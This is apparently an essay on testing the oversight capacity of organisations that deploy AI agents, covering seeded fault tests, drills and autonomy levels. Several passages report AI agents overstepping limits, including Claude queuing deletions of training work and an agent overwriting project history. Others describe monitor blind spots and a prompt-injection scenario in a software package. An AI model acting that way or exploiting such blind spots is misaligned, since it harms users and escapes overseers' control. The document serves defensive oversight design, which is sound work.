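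Experts can also be too quick to overrule an AI. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for early signs of cancer in the gullet. Experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, even though the AI's diagnosis was also correct. An expert overseer might similarly overrule an agent that is right.

Errors were far more common in all these experiments than they are in most agents' daily work. A resident who sees bad advice in half the cases soon becomes suspicious, while a reviewer at the payments company might approve several hundred good changes before seeing a bad one. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. This is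 weak evidence that suspicion fades quickly, because the second group included just six people. If the finding holds up, experts may do worse in real work than in these experiments.

### Whether training helps

A gate would also encourage organisations to train their overseers, so it matters whether training works. The recent trials don't show whether it does, because none of them compares trained overseers with untrained ones.

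*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The course evidently did not fully protect them from being misled, but they might have done worse without it.

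The doctors in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* scored higher on test cases after a course on using AI. They were also using AI by then, and no group used it without taking the course, so the improvement may have come from the AI alone.

Feedback may help more than lectures. Halfway through the coding study, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before seeing these results and 51% afterwards. Their checks became better targeted, though no more frequent. However, everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain part of the gain.

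### From missed errors to actual damage

Overseers clearly differ in what they catch, at least in experiments. The evidence that this affects how much damage agents do is thinner.

Anthropic compared manual approval with an automated monitor in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded the severity of any harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated monitor.

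These are shares of flagged sessions, and the shares of all sessions would be much smaller. They also can't show which mode is safer overall unless the system flags both at similar rates. If, hypothetically, it flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 monitored ones, 63 manual sessions and 72 monitored ones would be seriously harmful, which reverses the ranking. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

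Accident reports are consistent with Anthropic's comparison. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (a few cases involved both). The reports leave out the times when careless approval did no harm, so they can't show how much careful review would reduce the risk.

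In the *SWE-chat* sessions, code written entirely by the agent introduced security weaknesses at about 3.2 times the rate of code that people and agents wrote together. The comparison is rough, because people who leave all the coding to the agent may be less skilled or less worried about security to begin with. No published study appears to have measured overseers' skill and then counted the damage done by the agents they oversaw.

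### Testing the person or the arrangement

Anthropic's experiment raises an obvious criticism of oversight gates. If software catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 14%, an organisation could spend months training and testing its reviewers and still be far less safe than one that simply switched on the monitoring software. Some people would drop human review entirely. The full title of *The End of Code Review* (2026), for example, ends with the words "Coding Agents Supersede Human Inspection".

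The criticism is right about people who approve a stream of routine commands, since testing them individually would mostly show that they are bored. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* sensibly concludes that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states.

But people still have to do some of the oversight. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's history, whereas the person who gave that instruction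 knows what it meant. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems, and auto mode goes back to asking the user after the monitor repeatedly blocks the agent.

Someone also has to set up the monitor. By default it trusts only the project the agent is working on, and the organisation adds its own services and storage to the trusted list. A careless administrator could add too many, or let staff turn the monitor off.

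Limiting what an agent can access also matters. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the monitor works better than constant permission prompts. He worries more about outsiders who hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He imagines a software package whose instructions say that, before running the tests, the agent must download some files with a tool that steals data. He can't see how any monitor would stop that, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage.

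The better reply to the critics is therefore to test people, monitors and limits together. A second trial with AI-trained doctors supports this. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes 72 doctors who worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers had derived from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true gain could be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9. Both groups had AI training, so a test of the doctors alone would have missed the effect of the accuracy score and ratings.

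For the payments company, such a test would measure how many bad changes reach the live database, no matter whether a reviewer, a monitor or a spending limit stops the rest. The company could then decide for itself whether to hire another reviewer or buy better software.

If developers supply every customer with the same good monitor, switched on from the start, organisations will differ less in what they catch, and there will be smaller differences for an oversight gate to measure. Organisations would still differ in how they configure the monitor, what they let the agent reach and how quickly they can repair the damage when the monitor misses something. The size of those differences is unknown, because all of these experiments tested individuals and an oversight gate would test organisations.

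## How can oversight capacity be measured?

An oversight gate has to test a whole organisation, including its reviewers, monitoring software and backups. The share of an agent's harmful actions that the organisation prevents is hard to measure directly, because real harmful actions may be rare and nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed. An organisation can avoid both problems by measuring each step of its oversight separately, and by planting faults of its own to see what happens to them.

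### The parts of oversight capacity

An organisation can test five parts of its oversight capacity:

- coverage, the share of consequential actions that a person or monitor reviews;
- the catch rate, which here means the share of harmful actions under review that the reviewer or monitor recognises and tries to stop;
- the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that they wrongly flag;
- the time they need to intervene, compared with the time until the harm is final;
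- the ability to restore whatever the agent damaged.

Coverage, catch rate and speed multiply, because the organisation stops a harmful action only if it succeeds at all three. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmful actions. An organisation that reviews 90% of actions will look at 900 of them. If its reviewers catch 80% of those, they notice 720, and if they act in time on 70% of those, they stop 504:

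0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

About half of the harmful actions still do damage, even though each score is fairly high. The organisation can use the same arithmetic to decide what to fix. Reviewing every action would raise the share of harmful actions stopped in time to 56%, and catching every fault under review would raise it to 63%. Acting in time on everything the reviewers catch would raise it to 72%, so this organisation should probably work on speed before it pays for more training.

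Backups reduce the damage from the 496 actions that get through. Staff noticed 216 of these too late to stop them, but can start repairing the damage at once. They never noticed the other 280, and can repair that damage only if someone discovers it, perhaps through a customer complaint, while an undamaged backup still exists.

The organisation should measure oversight of each kind of consequential action separately, because an average can hide a dangerous gap. Reviewers might stop 70% of all faults in time but none of the deletions, which can be irreversible within seconds, as happened at PocketOS.

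Reviewers could catch every fault by rejecting everything, so a test has to count false alarms too. If 10 of every 1,000 changes are bad, a reviewer with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate will flag 8 bad changes and about 50 good ones. Whoever investigates will find nothing wrong with about six of every seven flagged changes, and may stop taking the alarms seriously.

Some warning signs can be measured without planting faults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests tracking how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long they look at each one and how often they overrule the agent. A reviewer who approves 200 changes an hour spends at most 18 seconds on each, which is probably too little for a complicated change. But a reviewer who approves changes slowly may not be paying attention either.

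### Seeded tests in other professions

A seeded test plants known faults in an overseer's ordinary work and counts how many the overseer catches. For AI agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting invented failures, outputs already known to be bad and replays of near misses. If a case comes from past activity, someone must first take ample time to work out the right answer. The organisation then compares that answer with what its reviewers decide under their normal workload. It must also ensure that a planted fault does no harm if a reviewer approves it.

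People who read cervical smears, airport X-rays and breast scans already take similar tests. Like an agent's reviewers, they look for rare, dangerous cases among many harmless ones. Only airports routinely hide the tests in everyday work, while the medical tests are more like exams.

#### Cervical smears in the United States

A cervical smear is a sample of cells that laboratory staff examine under a microscope for cancer and changes that could lead to it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* requires everyone who reads smears to take a test each year. They have two hours to examine ten slides and need a score of 90%.

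The consequences increase with each failure. Someone who fails takes another ten-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must provide training and re-examine every smear that person reads until they pass a 20-slide test. After a third failure, they must stop reading smears immediately and can start again only after completing 35 hours of further education and passing another 20-slide test.

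The cytology proficiency test penalises some mistakes more than others. According to *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (Birdsong, Howell and colleagues, 2006), pathologists who mistake a serious abnormality for a normal smear get no points for the slide and lose five more, so they fail even with nine perfect answers. If they call a normal smear seriously abnormal, they only miss out on the points for that slide. A test for an agent's reviewers could likewise penalise a missed change of bank details more heavily than a missed spelling error.

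Luck has a large effect on the result of a ten-slide test. If all slides were equally hard and every mistake carried the same penalty, someone who reads only 80% of slides correctly would have a 38% chance of scoring at least nine out of ten, and a 61% chance of passing in two attempts. On the 20-slide test, the same person would have a 21% chance of passing in one attempt.

Almost everyone passes the cytology proficiency test. The pass rate rose from 91% in 2005 (CMS, *Cytology Proficiency Test Results*) to 97% in 2025, when 8,535 people took the test (CMS, *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*). In 2025, the rate was lower, at 84%, among the 183 pathologists tested without a cytotechnologist, the specialist who usually screens the slides first.

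Test scores are only weakly related to performance in everyday work. *Do proficiency test results correlate with the work performance of screeners* (Keenlyside, Collins and colleagues, 1999) re-examined smears from 40,245 women to rank 81 screeners by how accurately they had read them, then compared this ranking with the screeners' test results. The correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

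Birdsong and colleagues, writing for a consortium of professional bodies, wanted the government to suspend the test. They argued that three pathologists were too few to decide the right answer for each slide, and that the test should assess whole laboratories because staff normally ask colleagues about difficult smears. Both criticisms are reasonable, although the professions had an obvious interest in an easier test. The second applies equally to an agent's reviewers. Two of the consortium's members, the College of American Pathologists and the American Society for Clinical Pathology, now run the tests, according to CMS's *Proficiency Testing Programs*.

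#### False weapons in airport baggage

Many airports use software that adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the software added it. If so, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a set threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

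Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake images, roughly the typical gap between a screener and the average, had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item.

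But the scores overstated the screeners' ability. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than they found of the false images. The airport could use the scores to tell good screeners from weak ones, but could not assume that someone who scores 90% would find 90% of real bombs.

The researchers also could not calculate a false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as a bottle of water, and the software did not separate these rejections from mistaken suspicions of a weapon. A company that wants to measure false alarms will need to plant some unusual but correct changes as well as bad ones.

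#### Breast-screening test sets in the UK

Everyone who reads breast X-rays for the UK's screening programmes must take part in the PERFORMS scheme. Twice a year, it issues a set of 60 cases that mixes difficult cancers with normal and harmless findings (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). The scheme compares readers with one another rather than against a fixed pass mark, and flags those who score far below the rest. They may then have their practice reviewed or receive more training.

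Chen and colleagues cite research showing that PERFORMS accurately reflects real work, though the difference it detects is fairly small. Among 452 readers in England between 2013 and 2016, those the scheme had flagged found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in practice, compared with 7.9 for the others.

Tests with fewer, harder-to-find cancers may better predict how well radiologists perform in practice. In *Correlation between screening mammography interpretive performance on a test set*, US radiologists' catch rates on sets with 15 hard-to-find cancers had a correlation of 0.46 with their catch rates in practice. For sets with 30 cancers, the correlation was close to zero. A test that plants faults in an agent's work to measure how well reviewers catch them should therefore probably use a few subtle faults rather than many obvious ones.

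In 2021, PERFORMS also targeted false alarms with an optional set meant to help readers recognise harmless features. The 317 readers who took the ordinary sets before and after it would have recalled a smaller share of women for more tests afterwards. There was no comparison group, so the fall may have had other causes.

### How many faults to plant

A company can test its reviewers by planting faults in the work they check. It can plant as many as they have time to review, whereas a hospital assessing a surgeon has to wait for complications to occur, so the company can decide in advance how sure it wants to be of how well its reviewers catch faults.

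If each planted fault is a separate, equally difficult test, an overseer with a catch rate of *p* has a *p*^*n* chance of catching *n* in a row. An overseer who catches 80% of faults has a 0.8^14, or 4.4%, chance of catching 14 in a row, and a worse overseer has a lower chance. A perfect run of 14 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the catch rate is above 80%. A run of 13 is slightly too short, because an overseer who catches 80% of faults has a 5.5% chance of achieving it, which is above the 5% limit.

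For any required catch rate, the test needs the smallest *n* for which *p*^*n* is no more than 0.05, or

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*p*).

| Catch rate to exceed | Faults to catch without a miss | Faults needed if one miss is allowed | Chance that an overseer who catches 99% has a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 87% |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 55% |

A test that requires a perfect score can fail good overseers. Someone who catches 99% of faults will fail the 29-fault test one time in four. A test with 46 faults and one permitted miss provides equally strong evidence, and the same overseer passes it 92% of the time.

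Allowing retakes makes a pass weaker evidence of competence. An overseer with an 80% catch rate has a 4.4% chance of passing the 14-fault test once, but a 20% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A gate should therefore count every attempt or make each retest longer, as the smear test does. The faults also need to differ, because catching 29 versions of the same misspelt surname is little more evidence than catching one.

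Comparing individual reviewers requires far more faults than testing the organisation. At the airport, Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener for a rough comparison. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a stricter standard that required 214 images on average. A company with five reviewers could show that the team catches more than 90% of faults long before it knew which reviewer was weakest.

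### When people and monitors miss the same faults

An organisation might test its reviewers and its automated monitor separately and then combine the results. The combined figure will be too high if both tend to miss the same faults.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, each of whom saw one dangerous command, shows how this happens:

| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
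| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The monitor missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, or 11.0%, and the testers missed 86.4%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 9.5% of the commands (0.110 × 0.864), and together they would catch 90.5%. They actually caught 943, or 89.6%.

That gap is small only because the testers caught so little. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they were about a third as effective on the commands where the organisation most needed them. Presumably some harmful commands were hard for both the testers and the monitor to detect.

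The overlap would matter much more with better reviewers. Suppose a monitor and a reviewer each catch 90% of harmful actions. If their misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But if the reviewer were also a third as effective on the actions the monitor missed, catching 30% of them, 7% would get past both.

Adding a second AI monitor may not help much, because it may miss the same faults as the first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim et al. (not the radiology researchers), which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An organisation should test the whole oversight system with planted faults, and test reviewers on faults the monitor has missed.

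### Why good scores can mislead

How an organisation tests people can change what they notice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers stayed at about 1% of the X-rays. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case, and they missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the same cancers.

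Knowing about the study may have helped, but Evans and colleagues think the main reason was that cancers were much more common in the second session. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. Either way, an exam would have suggested a catch rate of 88% when the rate in daily work was 70%. Hiding a few faults in an agent's work over several months would measure its reviewers' catch rate more accurately than an afternoon of testing, though much more slowly.

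Staff can know that their employer plants faults without knowing which faults are planted. Airport screeners, for example, know that software adds false images of threats to some bag scans. If these are the only threats they ever see, they may assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it added nothing. Airports therefore also need covert tests with real objects.

#### Artificial faults and familiar ones

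Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of an airport's false images looked unrealistic. Similarly, an employee who invents bad changes to test an AI agent's overseer might choose absurd amounts or obviously fake names, while the agent's own mistakes look plausible. Replaying the agent's real mistakes avoids some of this problem.

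Artificial faults can also be too hard. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety startup, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions to find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitor. Anthropic warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the monitor's miss rate on them is weak evidence of its miss rate in normal use.

People and software can both improve at a test without getting better at the job. The airport's average scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the same images before. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but others may have stayed in use much longer. Screeners also became harder to tell apart as more of them approached a perfect score, and the number of images needed for a rough comparison rose from 93 to 189.

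Apollo dealt with this by keeping some attacks secret. It showed Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the monitor, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed, while missing about 2% of those it had previously caught. So the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had been shown. An organisation could likewise write new faults for each test and keep them from the reviewers and whoever adjusts the monitor.

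#### Rare disasters and new staff

An overseer's ability to catch the worst faults is the hardest to measure, because few examples exist. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of chips. The monitor flagged the commands before they ran. A company might see such an incident once in several years, but it would need 59 varied and realistic examples to show a catch rate above 95%. A test made up mostly of spelling errors would measure very little of an overseer's ability to catch such incidents, however many faults it contained.

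Even excellent reviewers can miss something serious. *Evaluation of proficiency testing as a method of assessing competence* describes a regional UK scheme for cervical smears in which seven people who had proved their competence in six rounds missed an abnormal smear in the seventh. They were under test conditions and presumably paying close attention.

Scores also go out of date when people leave. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) reports that 59 new readers found 72% of the cancers in one PERFORMS set, compared with 86% for 726 more experienced readers. If an organisation's new and experienced reviewers performed at these rates, replacing a third of an experienced team with newcomers would lower its catch rate from 86% to about 81%.

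It is less clear how often to retest people who stay. Birdsong and colleagues found no evidence that the ability to read cervical smears declines within a year and recommended testing most staff every five years. AI agents change much faster than cervical cells, so a gate should probably require a new test whenever the developer replaces the model or several reviewers leave, not only at fixed intervals.

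### Shutdown and recovery drills

Seeded tests show whether an overseer notices a fault, but an organisation also needs drills to test whether the overseer can then stop the agent and repair the damage.

In a shutdown drill, staff receive an unannounced warning, perhaps at night, and have to cut off a live agent or a realistic copy of it. The organisation records when the warning arrived, when someone understood it, when they revoked the agent's access and when the last action took place. The last two times can differ because the agent may have started other agents that keep running after it stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that shutting down the main agent should also shut down the agents it started, and that every agent should have a time limit in case this fails. The drill should check both safeguards, and that the person on duty has the authority to stop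 the agent without waiting for a manager.

In a recovery drill, staff restore the records from a backup to a separate system and compare them with a known correct copy. They measure how long the restoration takes and how much recent work is missing. Even a quick restoration may lose most of a day's work, because a backup from midnight doesn't include the correct changes people made later that day.

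Drills are too expensive to repeat often enough for good statistics. By the same calculation as before, five successes in five drills show with 95% confidence only that the organisation succeeds more than 55% of the time. Drills are more useful for finding specific problems, such as an expired password or a backup that nobody can open. An organisation should hold some drills while its most knowledgeable engineer is on holiday.

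### Testing the payments company

Suppose both versions of the payments company spend several weeks on these tests. They treat any change to a customer's bank details as consequential, and count the harm as final when the next batch of payments goes out. The results are invented, but plausible:

| Measure | Trained reviewers | One busy engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-detail changes reviewed | 60% | 10% |
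| Planted faults caught | 27 of 30 | 6 of 10 |
| Good changes wrongly flagged | 2% | 1% |
| Caught faults stopped before the next payments | 95% | 50% |
| Shutdown drill | Agent stopped in 4 minutes | Agent stopped in 50 minutes |
| Recovery drill | Records restored in 2 hours | Backup incomplete |

The trained reviewers prevent 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 51%, of the harmful changes, while the engineer prevents 3%. The engineer raises fewer false alarms, but mainly because they rarely object to anything.

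The better company caught 27 of 30 faults, or 90%, but this shows with 95% confidence only that its true catch rate is above about 76%. If the gate required proof of an 80% rate, the company would need to test more faults.

The company's reviewers would easily notice if the agent overwrote the bank details on four thousand accounts. They would see about 2,400 of the bad changes, and even a 1% sample would contain about 40. They could easily miss a single wrong account number, because they never look at 40% of the changes. More training would barely help, since even a perfect catch rate would raise the share of such errors caught in time only from 51% to 57%. Reviewing every bank-detail change on the same schedule would raise it to about 86%. Holding each change until a reviewer had checked it would raise it to 90%, but that would bring back the approval step the company wanted to drop.

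## How much autonomy should a given oversight capacity earn?

The payments company with trained reviewers stops about 51% of harmful changes to bank details in time, and the company with one busy engineer stops 3%. Neither company can tell from its score alone what to let its agent do. A rate of 51% may be high enough if the agent almost never makes harmful changes or if those changes do little damage, and far too low otherwise.

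### What an agent can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for choosing an agent's level of autonomy at ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. They give each agent two ratings. Its capability level, from C1 to C5, describes what it is technically able to do. A C1 system might recognise patterns when someone calls it, a C3 agent can plan and complete a task that a person has defined, and a C5 agent could run a whole operation by itself. Its allowed level, from A1 to A5, describes how much it may do in a particular deployment.

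| Allowed level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Carry out a small task when someone calls it | Run each task and correct its errors directly |
| A2, "instructions on" | Recommend, but not act | Make the decisions and carry them out |
| A3, "eyes on" | Carry out a workflow, if each action has approval, is reversible or has a safeguard | Supervise and step in |
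| A4, "mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, even through irreversible actions | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
| A5, "mind off" | Make and carry out decisions within a policy | Write the policy beforehand |

The allowed levels resemble the five user roles, from operator to observer, but come with steps for choosing between them. The capability level sets a ceiling, so a C3 agent can have A3 at most. The company then uses its existing risk questionnaires to judge whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable. If the risk is too high, the company considers a lower level. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

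One of ExxonMobil's deployed agents looks for gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out their causes and starts jobs to fill them. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 because it can pursue the goal "find and fix data gaps" through several steps. They allow it only A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a bad repair job could corrupt data that other systems use. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. They rate it C3 but allow it only to give advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

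The paper's abstract lists "organizational readiness" among the reasons for holding the data agent below its ceiling, but Zheng and colleagues never measure it. They come closest when they call A4 "a level of delegation the organization is not prepared to accept", which describes the company's willingness rather than its ability. They also expect that an organisation might move from A2 to A3 as it gets better at undoing an agent's changes, but they set no test for this. A company that had never tested its backups could fill in the questionnaires honestly and still judge the risk acceptable.

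This gap matters even for the data agent. Zheng and colleagues justify A3 partly by arguing that its repairs are reversible, but they also warn that a bad job could introduce errors silently. A reversible error does damage until somebody notices it, so the right level of autonomy depends on how well the supervisor spots errors.

*AI-GRACE* comes closer to an oversight gate. Under this framework, an organisation lists what it needs to run an agent safely, such as access controls and payment records, and rates each item as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The organisation needs evidence that a tool works for this particular use, so backups that nobody has tried to restore would count as "not yet demonstrated". The worked example is a fictional bank, so it is unclear how well real companies would apply the framework.

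### Autonomy earned by the agent

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, bases autonomy mainly on the agent's own record. In the companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They advise developers to use performance data to decide when to relax these requirements, and deploying organisations to match human checks to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

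The overseer usually compiles the agent's record, so harmful actions the overseer misses are left out of it. Suppose an agent takes five harmful actions a month at each of two companies. An overseer who catches 89% of them will usually record four or five, while one who catches 14% will usually record one or none. The agent would look more reliable at the company with the worse overseer, and would earn more autonomy there if autonomy depended on this record.

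*AI-GRACE* has a rule that an absence of incidents counts as evidence only where the organisation could have detected them. Some missed errors come to light later, for example when customers complain, but a company can't count on that. It would be safer to build the agent's record under an overseer who has already passed a test. Even then, the record would show only how often the agent goes wrong, and a weaker overseer elsewhere would still miss more of its remaining mistakes.

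### A simple model of the losses

A company can combine the agent's reliability with the overseer's competence by estimating the loss that nobody prevents:

expected loss = *N* × *h* × (1 − *c*) × *D*.

Here *N* is the number of actions, *h* is the chance that an action is harmful, *c* is the share of harmful actions that the overseer catches in time, and *D* is the loss from each one that gets through.

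Suppose the payments company's agent takes 10,000 actions a month, 1 in 2,000 is harmful, and each harmful action costs $20,000. These figures are invented. Without oversight, the agent would take five harmful actions a month and cost the company $100,000. The table compares two catch rates from Anthropic's coding experiment, 14% for the human testers and 89% for the automated monitor. Either rate could be higher or lower with bank details.

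| Agent | Monthly loss if the overseer catches 14% | Monthly loss if the overseer catches 89% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 actions harmful | $86,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 actions harmful | $8,600 | $1,100 |

With the first agent, the better overseer saves the company $75,000 a month. Switching to an agent ten times as reliable saves even more, because the company loses less with that agent and the weaker overseer than with the first agent and the better overseer. Overseer competence is therefore one factor among several, and using the same pass mark for every agent would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

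#### Setting the pass mark

The company can also use the formula to set a minimum catch rate. Suppose it will accept a loss of $20,000 a month because dropping the approval step saves more than that in staff time. It must then catch at least 80% of the first agent's harmful actions. With the more reliable agent, the company would lose only $10,000 a month even if it caught nothing, so on this measure alone it needs no minimum.

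The trained reviewers stop 51%, short of the 80% needed, so the company would lose about $49,000 a month with the first agent. With these reviewers, each action has an expected loss of about $4.90, so the company could still let the agent take roughly 4,100 actions a month and stay within its loss limit. It could also reduce the loss from each mistake, perhaps by holding back large payments to a newly changed account.

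A company that fails the test also needs a safer alternative. If its staff must approve every change but catch only 14% of the harmful ones, it still loses $86,000 a month. It would do better to have the agent make fewer changes until its reviewers improve.

#### How far to trust the model

People tend to watch a reliable agent less closely, so *c* may fall as *h* falls. That would not change the ranking in this example, because the more reliable agent with no oversight costs less than the first agent with the better overseer.

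Showing that an agent is that reliable is harder. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 20,000 actions are harmful, the company would need about 60,000 actions, or six months of work, with no harmful ones, and someone would have to check every action thoroughly. If the developer replaced the model, the company would have to start again, although the developer could gather the evidence faster by combining records from many customers. Testing the overseer is much quicker, since catching 29 planted faults without a miss is enough to show a catch rate above 90%.

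### One permission at a time

The payments company should apply the model to each permission separately, because an average across all permissions can hide the most dangerous errors. It can sort permissions by whether it can reverse the action and by how many customers a single mistake could affect.

| Permission | Can the company reverse it? | Reach | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelt name | Yes | One customer | Reviewers check a sample |
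| Change one customer's bank details | Until the next payments go out | One customer | Reviewers check every change before then |
| Change many records at once | Yes, with a working backup | Thousands of customers | Approval, a limit on records per hour and a successful recovery drill |
| Delete the database and its backups | No | Every customer | Never allowed |

Under these conditions, a company can let its agent correct spelling even if its reviewers are mediocre, but having excellent reviewers does not automatically permit it to let the agent change thousands of records. *AI-GRACE* describes a fictional bank that divides its assistant's work in the same way. The assistant may look up account information and prepare payments by itself, but the customer has to approve each payment. If the payee changes after approval, the bank rejects the payment.

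Permissions that look safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records and send emails could leak those records. A company therefore has to assess all of an agent's permissions together whenever it adds one.

A possible loss can be serious enough to rule out a permission even if the expected loss is small. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each month that the agent destroys the database and every backup, which would cost $50 million and close the company. The expected loss is $5,000 a month, less than half of what the better overseer loses through the first agent's ordinary mistakes. But over five years the company has about a 0.6% chance of closing. It can cover the losses from wrong account numbers out of its monthly income, but it can't recover from closing, which would also hurt its customers. The 1 in 10,000 figure is also probably little more than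 a guess, because such disasters happen too rarely for anyone to measure their frequency. The company should keep the backups on a system that the agent can't reach.

### Probation in Utah

Utah has set up a probationary period, much like proctoring, for an AI system that renews prescriptions. The state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025 and published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

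A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The AI checks the prescription against a database, asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The original agreement has three phases:

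1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Utah has since made the first phase longer. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which counts prescriptions instead of patients. Now each group of medications needs its own 250, and the office must still approve the move. This is close to granting permissions one by one, which makes sense because 250 successful renewals of blood pressure tablets are poor evidence about renewing antidepressants. The state also removed two drugs from the approved list.

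#### What has happened so far

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal needs clinical judgement and complained that nobody had consulted it about the agreement. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

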